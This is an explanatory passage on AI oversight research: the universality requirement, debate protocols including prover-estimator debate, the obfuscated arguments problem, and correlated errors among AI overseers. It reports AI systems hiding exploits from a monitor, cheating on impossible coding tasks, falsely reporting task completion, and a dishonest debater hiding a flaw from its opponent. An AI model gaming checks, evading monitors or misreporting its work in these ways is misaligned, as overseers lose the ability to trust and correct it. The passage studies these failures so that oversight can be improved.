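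Universality also concerns what a policy knows now, not what it will do in new situations. A policy could behave well until someone factors a particular very large number and badly after that, without having worked out in advance what it would do. Training also selects among many possible policies, so it could find one that happens to fool the overseer. Christiano therefore suggests applying the universality requirement to the whole training process, including the selection.

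No one has shown that a real system is universal. Christiano's candidates include overseers that are trained together with the policy and have access to its data and internal activations. He doubts that any of them would qualify without further ideas. Debate, another of his candidates, has a much more developed theory.

### Debate over a single disputed step

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge less capable than either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large code change.

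1. One model writes the change, and the other looks for errors. The second model claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first model defends the function by tracing what it does with that input, step by step.
3. The second model disputes one step, a call to a library function. The first model cites the library's documentation.
4. The second model replies that the production system uses a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.
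5. The judge looks up the version and decides who is right.

The judge doesn't have to understand the whole change. In the general form, one model claims that a computation is correct, and the debate repeatedly divides the computation into parts until a single step remains for the judge to check. If each round halves the computation, a million steps take about 20 rounds. Refereed delegation is similar, but its referee recomputes the disputed operation, while a debate can end with a question that only human judgement can answer.

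During training, the winner of each debate earns a reward and the loser an equal penalty. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy, because the opponent can always lead the judge to the false step. The original theory assumed that both models have unlimited computing power, so an honest model can always find the false step, but real models might miss it.

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced this assumption with a limit on the honest model's work, in a version they call *doubly-efficient debate*. Suppose a computation takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory, and sometimes consults human judgement. They proved that a debate can decide its result with these resources:

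- the honest model takes on the order of $T\log T$ steps,
- the judge takes on the order of $S\log T$ steps,
- the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large $T$ is.

For a computation of a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20, so the honest model does roughly 20 times the original work, up to a constant factor. The result holds even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power. It also extends to human judgements that vary at random and to models that propose their own solutions. The main theorem for random judgements was checked in the proof language Lean.

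The method's main limitation is that the honest model must be able to write out its complete reasoning in a form that people could check if they had enough time. For the code change, it would have to fully document how and why every piece works. The method reduces human checking, but it doesn't cover work whose justification nobody could follow, which is the hardest case for an overseer who knows less than the component.

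The method uses two competing models because the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful model fail when the computation can query a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-model protocols for some such computations.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Letting debating models focus on one part of an argument means they don't have to write out the rest, but it creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest model can split an easy question into hard ones, so that its opponent can detect that the argument is wrong but can't find the false step.

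A dishonest model can make a false argument in which neither model can find the error. For example, suppose it claims that $x$, the product of two very large primes, is itself prime. A fast test shows that $x$ isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest model divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but neither model can tell which. If the honest model picks an interval with no factor, it loses. If it happens to pick one that contains a factor, the dishonest model divides that interval into ten more.

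An opponent who has to guess which of ten parts contains the false step in each of five rounds may have only a 1-in-100,000 chance of reaching it. Training would then reward the dishonest model in almost every debate. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen in debate experiments.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Prover–estimator debate*, the first model, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and predict whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and human judgement settles the question in the last round.

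Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and predicts that 90% is too low. With probability 0.9 the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and with probability 0.1 it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Hiding the flaw from both sides therefore earns the prover nothing, and the estimator needs only to be honest about its uncertainty.

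An honest prover faces the opposite risk. A dishonest estimator could make the whole argument appear to fail by slightly lowering the probability it assigns to each of many true claims. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be *$\rho$-stable*, meaning that changing each smaller answer with probability at most $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the positive studies, so the argument has $\rho = 4$. A proof with ten necessary steps has $\rho = 10$, because one wrong step breaks it.

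With $d$ rounds of division, the honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. A good estimator can limit any prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{\text{share of correct answers}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ gets smaller as the estimator uses more computation. To earn as much as an honest prover, a prover must therefore be right nearly all the time. Stability matters only for the honest prover. If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat it, but the protocol will also reject true claims that have no stable argument.

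With $\rho = 4$, five rounds and ten claims per round, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to give a useful signal, compared with 100,000 if the opponent guesses. But the theorem's limit on the computation needed for one debate grows in proportion to $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of claims per round. In this example, guaranteeing that more than 95% of answers are correct puts that limit at over $10^{23}$ calls to the prover's model, ignoring constant factors and the length of the question. The prover must also have a stable argument that it can fully answer on all but about one question in 400,000.

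A trained estimator might need far less computation than this worst case. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one from the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find the estimator another way. The guarantee also covers only average payoffs, so a judge can still be wrong about an individual question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

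| Form of debate | What the honest side must do | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with repeated division | Find the false step at any cost | Unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient | Somewhat more work than the full computation | A complete written argument that people could check |
| Prover–estimator | Give or challenge probabilities | A stable argument whose parts the prover can answer |

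For the coding pipeline, a stable argument could be a large set of overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test doesn't undermine the case for a patch. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs instead. They acknowledge that systematic errors in human judgement could still lead to the wrong result in the final round.

### Overseers that share the component's mistakes

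Most AI overseers today don't use these protocols; a model reads another model's work and gives a verdict. Such overseers failed badly in two of the 2026 experiments described earlier, even on code that a program could test. An AI judge was wrong about nearly half of the test repairs that could be checked, and the policy in Lu and colleagues' experiment learned to hide its exploits from an AI monitor. Debate with AI models as both debaters and judges has had some encouraging results, but mostly on standard datasets with known answers.

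Adding more AI overseers may help less than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. Suppose two overseers each miss a share $m$ of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of $c$. Both miss the same fault with probability

$$m^2 + c\,m(1-m)$$

If two overseers each miss 20% of faults, 4% of faults get past both when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second overseer adds nothing. Agreement between overseers is also weak evidence if they come from the same model family, as the two reviewers of the SWE-smith patches did.

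The overseer can share the component's mistakes. If the policy misreads an ambiguous task description, an overseer built from the same model may misread it in the same way and approve the result. Developers can try to avoid this by using an overseer from another model family, but the two models may still have learned from much of the same data.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader argument about work that people are bad at judging. They consider AI agents that do safety research and help decide whether the next model is safe. They assume the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work, but worry that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.

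Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are faulty and a reviewer catches 9 of them. If training eliminates exactly those 9, only 1 of the remaining 91 outputs is faulty, which is an improvement. But the reviewer, who used to catch 90% of faults, now catches none. An overseer who still relied on the 90% figure would treat a clean review as strong evidence that no faults remain, even though the reviewer misses the one that does. If that fault also earns more reward than honest work, further training will make it more common.

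Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers may miss these mistakes. AI agents make errors that people don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. They also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry, and future agents may use arguments that no person can follow. The paper cites evidence that current models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing a task in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that reviewers miss such behavior, and the paper says that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The monitoring experiment by Lu and colleagues is more direct evidence, because the overseer's detection rate fell as the policy trained against it.

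Results that each look sound can also mislead when the checks behind them share assumptions. Suppose an overseer thinks a component is as likely to be faulty as not, and runs ten checks. A sound component passes every check, and a faulty one passes each with probability 0.5. If the checks are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of a fault to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that lets any component pass. Ten passes then leave a 9% chance of a fault, and running more checks of the same kind hardly reduces it.

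According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight protocols don't combine such correlated evidence satisfactorily. Prover–estimator debate lets the estimator describe how the claims in one round depend on each other, but the work required grows exponentially with the number of claims, and a judgement about a model's safety may rest on hundreds of results.

Their argument about correlated errors rests on how developers build these models. They don't measure the size of the correlation, but they propose experiments that could. In one, a team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI agents' help. In another, non-specialists oversee work that experts can judge, and the experts' verdicts show which oversight methods help. An overseer of a training pipeline could run the same kind of test by giving a deliberately weaker checker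 tasks that the trusted check can still settle. The faults this checker misses would show what kinds of mistake get past an overseer who knows less than the component, though a more capable component might make different ones.
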